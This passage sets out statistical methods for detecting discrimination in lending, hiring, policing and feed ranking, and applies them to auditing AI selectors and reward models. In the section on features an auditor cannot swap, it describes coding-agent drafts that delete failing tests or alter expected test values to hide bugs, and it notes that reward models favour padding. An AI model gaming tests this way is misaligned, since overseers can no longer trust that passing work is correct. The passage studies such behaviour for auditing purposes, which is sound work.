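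Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016), in *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, applied the method to 5,181 mortgage loan originators, the licensed salespeople who help borrowers apply. They sent each originator two emails a week apart asking about a loan, and randomly varied the client's name and stated credit score. Originators replied to 68.3% of the emails with white names and 65.7% of those with Black names. A Black name reduced the chance of a reply by about as much as a credit score 71 points lower.

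| Experiment | Outcome | White names | Black names | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | Callback | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 | 1.50 |
| Kline and colleagues | Contact within 30 days | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 | 1.09 |
| Hanson and colleagues | Reply to an email | 68.3% | 65.7% | 2.6 | 1.04 |

The differences are similar, but the ratios are far apart because the overall response rates differ so much. Someone who saw only the ratios might conclude that discrimination by employers had nearly disappeared between 2002 and 2021.

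These experiments measure the effect of a name but don't explain it. An employer might dislike Black applicants or assume that they are less productive on average. American law forbids discrimination for either reason, so the distinction matters more to economists than to courts.

### Why one pair proves little

In the mortgage experiment, 3,882 originators heard from one client with a white name and one with a Black name. About 50% replied to both and 16% to neither. Another 17.9% replied only to the white client, and 16.1% replied only to the Black client.

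A third of the originators therefore treated the two clients differently, but the differences almost cancel. Most of these differences probably had nothing to do with race. An originator may, for example, have been busy one week and free the next. The evidence of discrimination is the net difference of 1.8 points, which is just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.057). Hanson and colleagues get a clearer result (p = 0.002) when they compare reply rates for all the emails, including those to originators who heard from two clients of the same race.

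Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Suppose a language model picks one of eight loan applications for fast approval. An auditor takes 1,000 saved lists and chooses one application at random from each. The auditor then runs the model on each list twice, once with a typically white name on that application and once with a typically Black one. The model picks the application only under the white name in 65 lists, and only under the Black name in 35. (The numbers are invented.) If names made no difference, the two counts would differ only by chance, and the gap in standard errors is

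(65 − 35) / √(65 + 35) = 3

which is strong evidence that the name matters. The total of 100 changed outcomes is not. If the auditor ran the model twice on identical lists, perhaps 90 outcomes would change anyway. An audit needs this control run, because otherwise it's easy to mistake the model's ordinary inconsistency for a large effect.

### The Heckman-Siegelman objection

In 1993 James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that even a perfectly run correspondence study can find discrimination where there is none or miss it where it exists. Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012) sets out the argument formally.

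An employer calls an applicant whose quality seems to exceed some threshold. The résumé shows part of that quality, and the employer has to guess the rest. Suppose this unseen part averages zero in groups A and B but varies more in group B. If the résumés are weak, an applicant needs a lot of unseen quality to reach the threshold, and more people in group B have that much. If the résumés are strong, only applicants with very poor unseen quality miss the threshold, and group B has more of those too. An unbiased employer therefore favours group B when the résumés are weak and group A when they are strong.

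In symbols, let X be the quality shown on the résumé, c the threshold, γ any penalty for belonging to group B, and σ the standard deviation of the unseen part. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the callback rate is

Φ[(X + γ − c) / σ]

for group B, and the same formula without γ gives the rate for group A. The table takes σ to be 1 for group A and 1.25 for group B.

| Résumé quality compared with the threshold | Group A | Group B, no bias | Group B, penalty of 0.25 |
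|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 below | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.1% |
| 0.5 below | 30.9% | 34.5% | 27.4% |
| 1 above | 84.1% | 78.8% | 72.6% |

With no bias, group B gets 72% more callbacks than group A for the weakest résumés and about 6% fewer for the strongest. With a penalty of 0.25 against it, group B still gets more callbacks for the weakest résumés, so a study that sent only those would make employers appear to favour the group they are penalizing.

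A fictional applicant has no unseen quality, so if every employer reasoned identically from the same résumé, they would all make the same decision. The model therefore needs another source of variation. Neumark suggests that employers may guess at the unseen quality, with guesses that vary as much as real quality does in that group, or that unseen quality may matter more at some firms than at others. Neither is implausible, but the size of the effect in real studies depends on how employers think.

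### Neumark's correction

Researchers can separate γ from σ by sending résumés of several quality levels. When unseen quality varies more, résumé quality has less effect on who clears the threshold for a callback.

The table's last column shows how this works. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert each callback rate into the number of standard deviations that produces it. For the two lower résumé levels, 6.7% and 30.9% become −1.5 and −0.5 for group A, while 8.1% and 27.4% become −1.4 and −0.6 for group B.
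2. Compare how much the better résumé helps. It adds 1.0 for group A but only 0.8 for group B, so σ is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as large in group B.
3. Multiply group B's values by 1.25, which gives −1.75 and −0.75. Both are 0.25 below the values for group A, and that is the penalty.

The correction assumes that employers use a threshold and that unseen quality follows a known distribution, here the normal distribution. It also assumes that at least some qualifications add the same amount to perceived quality in both groups. This assumption is the most doubtful, because employers might give a Black applicant less credit for the same qualification. A study that varies several qualifications can partly check this. If only the spread of unseen quality differs between the groups, every qualification should lose the same proportion of its effect in group B.

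Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. They suggest that employers pay less attention to Black applicants' qualifications or discount those qualifications more. On Neumark's assumptions, the weaker response would instead mean that unseen quality varies more among Black applicants. Because callback rates are so low, Neumark's model places the résumés well below the callback threshold, where more variation raises the chance of a callback. The raw gap would then understate the discrimination.

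*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) applied the correction to ten studies that had all originally found discrimination. The four housing studies still found it after the correction. In the six labour-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. One of these estimates had suggested a somewhat surprising bias against British immigrants in Canada.

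An estimate can lose significance even when there was discrimination, because estimating σ as well as γ makes the result less precise. The larger problem is that few studies allow the check. Neumark and Rich count more than 80 field experiments since 2000, but most sent applicants of only one quality level.

### The same effect in an optimizer

In best-of-N, the threshold for each candidate is the highest score among its rivals, so it rises with N. This is the tail competition effect, in which the category with the wider spread of scores is over-selected from long lists. Suppose flagged candidates are rare and have the same average score as the rest, but a spread 1.25 times as wide, as in the example above. With Gaussian scores, their selection ratio is exactly 1 at N = 2, about 1.3 at N = 8 and about 2.4 at N = 64.

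An auditor who can see the scores doesn't need Neumark's correction, because they can compare the two spreads directly. When only the choices are visible, as with some language-model selectors, the auditor should follow Neumark's design advice to test candidates of varied quality, because a result from weak candidates alone may not hold for strong ones.

It is harder to decide whether the effect counts as a fault. Neumark and Rich treat it as an artefact of sending similar résumés to every employer, and argue that it would disappear if the fictional applicants were as varied as the real ones. But an optimizer with long lists does choose from the top of the distribution, so the extra flagged actions are real. A paired audit might find that adding the flag to a candidate leaves its average score unchanged, even though the selection ratio is 2.4. Both results would be correct, because the audit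 measures the response to the flag alone, while the ratio also reflects everything that comes with the flag. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, reward models similarly penalized a keyword in matched pairs of answers but still selected more answers containing it.

### Rewriting a candidate

In a paired audit, the auditor takes a saved list of candidates, rewrites one so that only the flagged feature changes, and has the optimizer choose again. It's best to do this in both directions, removing the feature from candidates that won and adding it to candidates that lost. Swapping a name is easy, but changing most features of a written answer requires an editor, and the editor may change other things as well.

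He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use this kind of test to find out what reward models respond to. They train a language model to suggest features that might explain why one of two answers to the same prompt scored higher. A second language model then adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. A feature passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

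They tested three reward models on 300 new pairs of answers each, with three suggestions per pair. After training, between 38% and 48% of suggestions passed in both directions, depending on the reward model and on which language model made the suggestions. Without special training, 35–38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed. Even the best method's suggestions failed more often than they passed, although the suggestions usually sounded reasonable. An auditor who reads a few winning candidates and guesses why they won will probably often be wrong too.

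A pass is also weak evidence that the attribute changes which answer is chosen. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", one hypothesis was that the reward model favours answers that begin with a direct reply. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, and moving the direct reply away from the start of the stronger answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. Both scores moved as predicted, but the stronger answer would still have won after either edit or both. An effect of this size would change the choice only when the candidates were already close. An audit of over-selection therefore needs to rerun the choice on realistic lists of candidates, as well as the scoring.

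Some edits change more than intended. In another example, about waves, the suggested feature was asking the user which type of wave they meant. The editor put that question at the end of the weaker answer, where it replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. The score rose by about 2.5, but some of that rise may have come from removing the irrelevant question.

Testing in both directions doesn't remove every such problem. Adding a feature often makes an answer longer, and removing it shortens the answer. A reward model that favors longer answers could therefore pass both tests for a feature it ignores. He and colleagues tell the editor to preserve length as far as possible, but an auditor could also add a neutral sentence of the same length as a control.

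Rewriting an answer with a language model can change its score, because the model leaves traces of its own style. To deal with this, Reber and co-authors rewrite each answer twice, first removing the feature and then putting it back, and compare the two rewritten versions. Since the model has rewritten both, its style should affect them about equally.

He and colleagues also used the tests to improve reward models. For RM-Mistral-7B, they looked at cases where the model disagreed with human judges and kept the features that passed both ways, including padding, formal wording and repeating the user's details back to them. They then trained the model on examples in which the worse answer had one of these features. Its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain came from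 extra training and about 2.5 points came from targeting the features.

### Features that an auditor can't swap

An auditor can change the name on a loan application and leave everything else the same, but many flagged actions can't be edited this cleanly. If a draft command deletes a failing test, a version that leaves the test alone also leaves it failing. A selector that rewards progress may then choose the original because more tests appear to pass, even if it doesn't favor deletion itself. The edit changes both the flagged feature and what the action achieves, and careful editing can't separate the two.

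This limits automatic rewriting in particular. He and colleagues sensibly instruct the editor to return nothing when it can't make a suitable local edit, so the method works best for wording, layout and tone. An auditor who tested only easily edited features could find a selector neutral on all of them and learn nothing about how it treats deleted tests.

For some actions, the auditor can change the task instead. For example, a draft might change a test's expected result from 10 to 12. The edit is correct if the task's specification now requires 12, but it hides a bug if the specification requires 10. The command and its immediate effect are the same in both versions of the task, because the test passes either way. If the selector picks the draft equally often in both, it isn't accounting for whether the edit is legitimate.

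Changing the task may alter the appeal of the rival drafts as well as that of the test edit. For example, a draft that fixes the code to return 10 is a good solution in one version of the task and a bad one in the other. The auditor can reduce this problem by using rivals that are equally useful in both versions, such as commands that only read files, but the lists are then less like the ones the selector is given in ordinary use.

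## Lending records: approval rates and repayment

Paired audits test how lenders respond to invented applicants, while lenders' own records cover real people, including who applied, who was approved and who repaid. Economists use these records for two kinds of test. A *benchmark test* compares decision rates between groups, such as the share of applicants approved, usually after adjusting for recorded differences. An *outcome test* compares how approved cases turned out between groups. Either test can indicate discrimination where there is none or miss it where it exists, and audits of optimizers can go wrong in the same ways.

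### Approval rates and omitted variables

The simplest benchmark test divides one group's approval rate by another's. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, call this the adverse impact ratio and describe it as the most common way to assess the fairness of algorithmic lending. It is also the measure closest to the selection ratio. When there are two groups of applicants and one is flagged, it equals the selection odds ratio.

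Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants with a clean payment history and 40% of applicants with missed payments, regardless of group. If 80% of group A and 50% of group B have clean histories, the lender approves 80% of group A and 65% of group B. Group B's approval rate is 0.81 times group A's, and all of the gap comes from payment history. An analyst who compares applicants with the same history will find no gap. If the records leave out payment history, the analyst will probably still find a gap after adjusting for income, and may blame the lender.

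This omitted-variable bias can also hide discrimination. If group B had the better payment histories, a lender that penalized group B might still approve both groups at the same rate.

The best-known dispute over omitted variables concerns mortgages in Boston. American lenders have to disclose data on mortgage applications, including the applicant's race, but in the early 1990s these data didn't cover credit history. Alicia Munnell and co-authors at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked lenders for the missing details. In their study, published in its final form in 1996, adjusting for these details made the racial gap in rejections much smaller but didn't remove it. Critics replied that the data contained errors and still lacked some of what loan officers knew, such as whether they could verify an applicant's information. Adjusting for more variables was unlikely to settle the argument,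 because another might always be missing.

Lending software makes the problem worse for outsiders, since its models often use thousands of proprietary variables. But even an analyst who has all of them and adjusts for every one will find no racial gap if the model doesn't take race as an input, however badly it treats one group. Such a model gives the same answer to any two applicants whose inputs match.

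### Adjusting for too much

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, examine this opposite error, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres named included-variable bias. Ayres's example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which ruled out most of its Black employees. The court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the rule illegal, whatever the company's motive. The case established the doctrine of *disparate impact*, under which a rule can be discriminatory if it harms a protected group without adequate justification. *Disparate treatment*, by contrast, means basing decisions on race or another protected trait.

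Adjustment can hide the harm. Suppose that 60% of white employees and 20% of Black employees have diplomas, and that the company promotes half of the employees with diplomas and no one else. It then promotes 30% of white employees and 10% of Black employees. An analyst who adjusts for diplomas compares only people with the same education, finds equal promotion rates, and reports no disparity, even though the diploma rule caused the whole gap.

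Redlining, the historical practice of denying mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods, worked the same way. An analyst who adjusts for neighbourhood will find no discrimination, because the lender discriminated by neighbourhood.

Jung and colleagues' solution, risk-adjusted regression, adjusts for a variable only as far as it predicts the outcome that the decision-maker is supposed to care about. They applied it to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon, so the relevant outcome is whether a frisk would find one. The method has three steps:

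1. Use everything on record, including race, to estimate each person's probability of carrying a weapon.
2. Compare how often officers frisked people of different races who had the same estimated probability.
3. Test how far the result would change if officers had also relied on something that the records leave out.

Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups. Adjusting for every recorded detail reduced this ratio to about 1.2, but adjusting only for the risk that a pedestrian carried a weapon left a substantially larger gap. That risk poorly explains the higher frisk rates, because Jung and colleagues estimate that 2.7% of the white pedestrians carried weapons, compared with 1.5% of the Black and 1.7% of the Hispanic pedestrians.

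They also tested the method on simulated stops in which the chance of a frisk depended on other recorded details but not directly on race. Adjusting for all those details showed, correctly, that race had no direct effect. But among simulated people who were equally likely to carry a weapon, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 to 1.7 times as high for minorities. Risk-adjusted regression recovered that figure almost exactly.

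The method's main weakness is that its first step estimates the risk of a weapon using only people whom officers frisked. If officers also responded to suspicious answers that they didn't write down, the people they frisked were riskier than their records suggest, and the model overestimates the risk of everyone else. The third step shows how much such a factor would change the result but can't show whether the factor exists. The method also assumes that the decision has one clear purpose. If finding a weapon near a school matters more than finding one elsewhere, the probability of a weapon is only a rough guide to whether a frisk was justified.

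Adjusting an optimizer's selection ratio for command length can hide a fault, just as adjusting for diplomas can. Adjusting for an independent estimate of each candidate's value would be better, but the auditor needs a way to estimate the value of candidates that never ran.

### Becker's outcome test

In a 1993 magazine column titled "The Evidence Against Banks Doesn't Prove Bias", the economist Gary Becker proposed a way to avoid these adjustments. He reasoned that if a bank demands more of minority applicants than of white ones, the minority applicants it approves will be unusually safe, so their loans should be repaid more often and earn more. If the bank applies one standard, the approved borrowers in both groups should do about equally well, even if one group is less creditworthy overall. The test uses only the results of the approved loans, so the analyst doesn't have to see everything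 the loan officer saw.

James Berkovec and co-authors applied this idea to government-insured mortgages in the 1990s. They found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than other borrowers with similar recorded characteristics. By Becker's reasoning, Black borrowers would have defaulted less often if lenders had held them to a higher standard. But the test compares average default rates, while a lender's standard affects which applicants barely qualify, so the result is weaker evidence against discrimination than it seemed.

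### Infra-marginality

Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying, and judges those chances accurately. In group A, half of the applicants have a 95% chance and half have a 75% chance. In group B, one-tenth have a 95% chance and the rest have a 75% chance. All of them clear the cut-off, so the lender approves everyone. The repayment rates are

group A: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 75% = 85%

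group B: 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 75% = 77%

Under the outcome test, the lender would appear to demand more of group A, although the standard was the same. The repayment gap arises because group A has more applicants far above the cut-off. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*.

The outcome test can also miss a double standard. Suppose group A stays the same, but half of group B has an 85% chance of repaying, the other half has a 75% chance, and the lender requires at least 80% from group B. The lender now rejects every group B applicant with a 75% chance while approving every group A applicant with the same chance. Approved borrowers in both groups repay at 85%, so the test doesn't detect the double standard. Higher default rates among Black borrowers, like those Berkovec and co-authors found, therefore can't rule out a higher standard for Black applicants.

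An optimizer's actions raise the same difficulty. An auditor might find that a coding agent's test edits were legitimate more often than its other commands were useful. That could mean that the selector is strict about test edits, or that most of the candidate test edits were obviously correct.

### Estimating the cut-offs

In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel try to estimate the cut-offs themselves, using data on police searches of vehicles. Here a lower cut-off is harsher, because officers search on weaker evidence. In their model, an officer estimates the probability that a stopped driver has contraband and searches if it exceeds a cut-off for the driver's race. The search rate is the share of drivers above the cut-off. The hit rate, the share of searches that find something, is the average probability among those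 drivers.

These two rates don't determine the cut-off. In one of their constructed examples, officers search 71% of red drivers with a hit rate of 39%, and 64% of blue drivers with a hit rate of 44%. Red drivers have the higher search rate and the lower hit rate, so the benchmark and outcome tests both suggest bias against them. Both tests would be right if the cut-off were 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. But cut-offs of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers produce the same four figures if blue drivers' probabilities are more spread out, and the bias would then be against blue drivers.

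Simoiu and colleagues' *threshold test* uses differences between police departments to narrow down the possibilities. Each race in each department has two observed rates and three unknowns: the cut-off, and the average and spread of drivers' probabilities. The test assumes that the average and the spread each combine a race effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every race. With 100 departments and four racial groups, this leaves 606 unknowns to estimate from 800 observed rates. The test also assumes that drivers' probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

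They applied it to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for white and Black drivers are nearly equal, but the estimated cut-off for Black drivers is less than half the cut-off for white drivers. The simple tests give conflicting results for Asian drivers, because officers searched them less often than white drivers but also found contraband less often. The threshold test estimates similar cut-offs for Asian and white drivers.

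In Raleigh, whose police department is the second largest in the data, the two tests point in opposite directions. Officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, with hit rates of 16% and 13%. The lower hit rate for white drivers suggests bias against them under the outcome test. The threshold test estimates a search cut-off of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. Under this test, the hit rate is higher for Black drivers because more of them were very likely to have contraband. Simoiu and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search because the officer had seen suspected contraband, and such searches succeeded 52% of the time statewide.

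The estimates held up fairly well in simulations where the cut-off varied at random from one stop to the next. A cut-off that varies for a reason related to race is a bigger problem. If officers search more readily at night, and a larger share of the drivers they stop then are Black, the test will estimate a lower cut-off for Black drivers even if officers ignore race. Jung and colleagues also point out that the result depends partly on the model's assumed form and on the starting assumptions about its unknowns.

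### Combining decision rates and outcomes

The combined test in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) requires only each group's approval and repayment rates. It indicates lending discrimination against group B if the lender approves group B less often and approved borrowers in group B repay more often. If the group with the lower approval rate also has the lower repayment rate, the result is inconclusive.

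The test relies on the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. As applicants' estimated chance of repaying increases, the share who belong to group B must either rise steadily or fall steadily, so that one group is stronger across the whole range.

Under this condition, the two findings can occur together only if the lender sets a higher cut-off for group B than for group A.

- If group B is the stronger group, more of its applicants clear a common cut-off, and lowering group B's cut-off only adds to them. Group B can't have the lower approval rate.
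- If group B is the weaker group, its approved borrowers repay less often at a common cut-off, and lowering group B's cut-off adds riskier borrowers. Group B can't have the higher repayment rate.

At least one of the two findings is therefore impossible, whichever group is stronger. In the lending example with a single 70% cut-off, repayment rates were 85% and 77% but approval rates were equal, so the combined test correctly does not indicate discrimination.

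The condition fails when one group's chances of repaying are much more spread out than the other's. In another constructed example, a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of red applicants, who repay at 62%, and 38% of blue applicants, who repay at 67%. The combined test wrongly reports discrimination against blue applicants because their chances are more spread out. Heckman and Siegelman object to correspondence studies for the same reason. Unequal spread is a particular worry for optimizers because a flagged category can easily have a wider spread of scores than the other candidates, as wrong answers often did in Yano and co-authors' data.

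To see how common such failures are, Gaebler and Goel examined data on online loans, police searches, law students' bar exam results and reoffending by defendants. The condition held approximately in all four. They then simulated decisions with a wide range of cut-offs, both equal and unequal between groups. When the combined test indicated discrimination, it almost always identified the right group, while the outcome test alone often indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-maker favoured. The combined test was inconclusive more often when the groups differed a lot in underlying rates. These checks used estimated risks, partly because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so the results are encouraging but can't prove that the condition holds.

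Gaebler and Goel applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops made in 2022 by 56 California police agencies. It found discrimination in searches against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The outcome test alone suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which Gaebler and Goel consider implausible given earlier research.

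The combined test is more conservative than the threshold test. On the statewide figures for North Carolina, it would also indicate discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers, but in Raleigh it would be inconclusive about Black drivers. It doesn't measure how far apart the cut-offs are, but it needs only two rates per group. Many published outcome tests, including those by Berkovec and co-authors, didn't include decision rates, which makes their results harder to interpret.

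### Cases at the margin

Infra-marginality would disappear if analysts could look only at borrowers who barely qualified. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang took a similar approach to bail decisions in 2018. Their method works when chance largely determines which official handles a case and some officials are more lenient than others. People approved only by the lenient officials are close to the margin.

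Suppose a bank assigns applications to loan officers at random. Its strict officers approve 60% of group A, and 88% of those borrowers repay. Its lenient officers approve 70%, and 86% repay. For every 100 applicants from group A, the strict officers make 52.8 loans that are repaid, and the lenient officers make 60.2. The ten extra approvals add 7.4 repaid loans, so marginal borrowers in group A repay 74% of the time.

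In group B, the strict officers approve 40%, of whom 90% repay, and the lenient ones approve 50%, of whom 89% repay. The same calculation gives 44.5 − 36 = 8.5 repaid loans from ten extra approvals, or 85%. The bank therefore rejects group B applicants who are safer than the riskiest group A applicants it accepts. (The calculation assumes that a lenient officer approves everyone a strict officer would.)

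Ivan Canay, Magne Mogstad and Jack Mountjoy object that such a gap shows bias only if the decision-maker cares about nothing but the measured outcome and, possibly, the group. A bank might require a higher chance of repayment on small loans because they earn little interest relative to the cost of the paperwork. If group B applies mostly for small loans, its marginal borrowers will repay more often even if loan officers ignore group membership. An analyst who knows the loan sizes can correct for this by comparing loans of the same size. If officers respond to something unrecorded, the analyst can't make that correction, and the test again has an omitted-variable problem.

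The method also needs several decision-makers with different standards, and a lender that uses one model for every application has only one decision-maker. Someone with access to the model can look directly at applicants who score just above the cut-off, but outsiders usually can't.

### An audit of an online lender

The tests so far check whether a decision-maker applies different cut-offs to different groups, and most of them assume that it judges risk accurately. A lending model may apply the same cut-off to every group but still misjudge the risk of one of them. In an audit released in December 2025, Coots and colleagues looked for this kind of error at an American online lender.

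They measured profit instead of repayment. A lender that sets interest rates by risk should earn about the same return from safe and risky borrowers, because the higher interest makes up for the defaults. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on one-year loans, and that borrowers who default pay nothing. It has to charge 13.7% to a borrower with a 95% chance of repaying and 20% to one with a 90% chance. If it overestimates the riskier borrower's chance as 92%, it charges 17.4% and earns only about 5.7% on average. An unusually low return from one group therefore suggests that the lender charges its members too little for their risk, and an unusually high return suggests that it charges them too much.

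The company makes unsecured personal loans, and software takes every approval and pricing decision. It gave the researchers two sets of data:

- 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with each borrower's monthly repayments
- 125,345 applications for three-year loans from 2021 to 2023, including rejected applications and offers that applicants turned down

Both included every variable that the company's model used to estimate risk, which outside researchers rarely get. US law prohibits lenders from collecting applicants' race or gender for such loans, so the company estimated the probability of each race from surname and location, and gender from first name. The researchers used these probabilities as weights, so a borrower with a 70% chance of being white counted as 0.7 of a white borrower.

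They then combined each group's monthly payments and calculated the annual return on the money lent.

| Borrowers | Average interest rate (APR) | Default rate | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

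Loans to Black borrowers and to men earned less, which suggests that these groups got relatively favourable prices. Black borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers on average, but the difference was too small to cover their additional defaults. Women paid almost the same rates as men but defaulted less often, so they paid too much for their risk. A benchmark test of interest rates would instead have suggested discrimination against Black borrowers and equal treatment of men and women.

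The researchers checked two other explanations. One was that a group's loans could earn less because its borrowers were safer, since the company deliberately seeks a higher return from riskier borrowers. But Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest groups, and the company's own profit targets for them were among the highest, so their loans should have earned slightly more than average.

Black and male borrowers might also have been better at shopping around, and so accepted only the cheapest offers. To test this, the researchers predicted the return if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for, and found similar gaps. The prediction relies on data from borrowers who accepted their loans, and they may differ from those who went elsewhere.

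Their explanation is *miscalibration*, meaning that predicted default rates don't match actual ones. The company withheld its own risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same variables, without race or gender. The substitute underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women, but was accurate for the other groups. The company's prices showed the same pattern. Among borrowers with the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. This second check doesn't depend on the substitute model, and a regulator could repeat it with only interest rates, defaults and estimated demographics.

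A model can make such errors without using race. Suppose that among applicants with identical records, 10% of group A and 14% of group B default, and three-quarters of these applicants belong to group A. A model that isn't given the group will estimate an 11% risk for all of them. That is one point too high for group A and three points too low for group B, so the smaller group has the larger error. Coots and colleagues suggest that such differences may arise because some borrowers have less access to family or friends who can help in a crisis, which no permitted variable records, but they say the exact cause is hard to establish. An optimizer can make the same kind of error if its score omits something that differs between flagged and unflagged actions, even if it never uses the flag.

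When the researchers added race and gender to their substitute model, its predictions matched actual default rates for every group. Its overall accuracy rose only from 0.665 to 0.667 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so an auditor who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem. The researchers estimate that using the corrected model would lower the approval rate for Black applicants by about three percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Women's approval rate would rise by about 1.5 points, and men would pay about 0.3 points more in interest.

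Lenders can't legally make this correction, because basing prices on race or gender is disparate treatment. But Coots and colleagues argue that leaving the error in place could be disparate impact, since the price gaps don't reflect creditworthiness. A federal rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed disparate-impact liability from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a second lawsuit to overturn the rule. Mortgage lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws still recognize it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

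The audit covers one lender, and estimating race from names and locations may have made the racial gaps look smaller than they were. Three-year loans from 2019 also ran through the pandemic, so some of the difference in returns may reflect shocks that the lender couldn't have priced. The pandemic is less of a problem for the calibration result, because the researchers trained their substitute model on loans from the same period and it still misjudged the same groups.

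An analyst also learns little from a profit test about who gets a loan. If a lender rejected a random half of its Black applicants and priced the remaining loans correctly, every group would be equally profitable. Approval rates would show the gap, but the analyst would again have to decide what to adjust for.

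## Audits of feeds, advertising and hiring tools in use

Coots and colleagues had access to a lender's applications, rejections and model inputs. Auditors of social media feeds and ad platforms usually see only what the system chose, so they need a substitute for the base rate. Some compare the feed with the posts a user would have seen in chronological order, while others run a second ad for the same audience.

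### Twitter's ranking and the chronological feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter (now X) with 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user. The ranking favours posts the user is likely to react to, for example by replying or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about both sets, mixed in random order.

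Users rated the ranked posts 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the chronological ones, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile towards the user's political opponents. Among political posts alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Labels from GPT-4 gave similar results.

Converting these effects into selection ratios requires the base rate. If 10% of posts in the chronological feed are hostile, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no feature is 0.3, so a rise of 0.24 standard deviations is about seven percentage points, a ratio of 1.7. If 40% are hostile, the same effect is about 12 points, a ratio of 1.3.

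For each post, users also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political posts. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so the political posts that held users' attention differed from those they said they wanted.

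The researchers also picked the ten posts that each user most wanted to see from that user's 20 or so. This selection was less angry and hostile than Twitter's, but mainly because it had fewer posts from the user's opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what users say they want could therefore reduce anger while showing people more of what they already agree with.

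The chronological feed is a sensible baseline, since users can choose it, but it isn't the list that the ranking model scored. Twitter's ranking also considers posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. If those posts tend to be angrier, the ranked feed could contain more anger even if anger had no effect on the scores. The audit can't separate the effect of which posts were considered from the effect of how they were scored.

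### A randomized experiment on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The main sample was 4,965 people, several hundred of whom also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds. The last column of the table shows the algorithmic share divided by the chronological share.

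| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | 1.03 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.27 |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | 1.22 |

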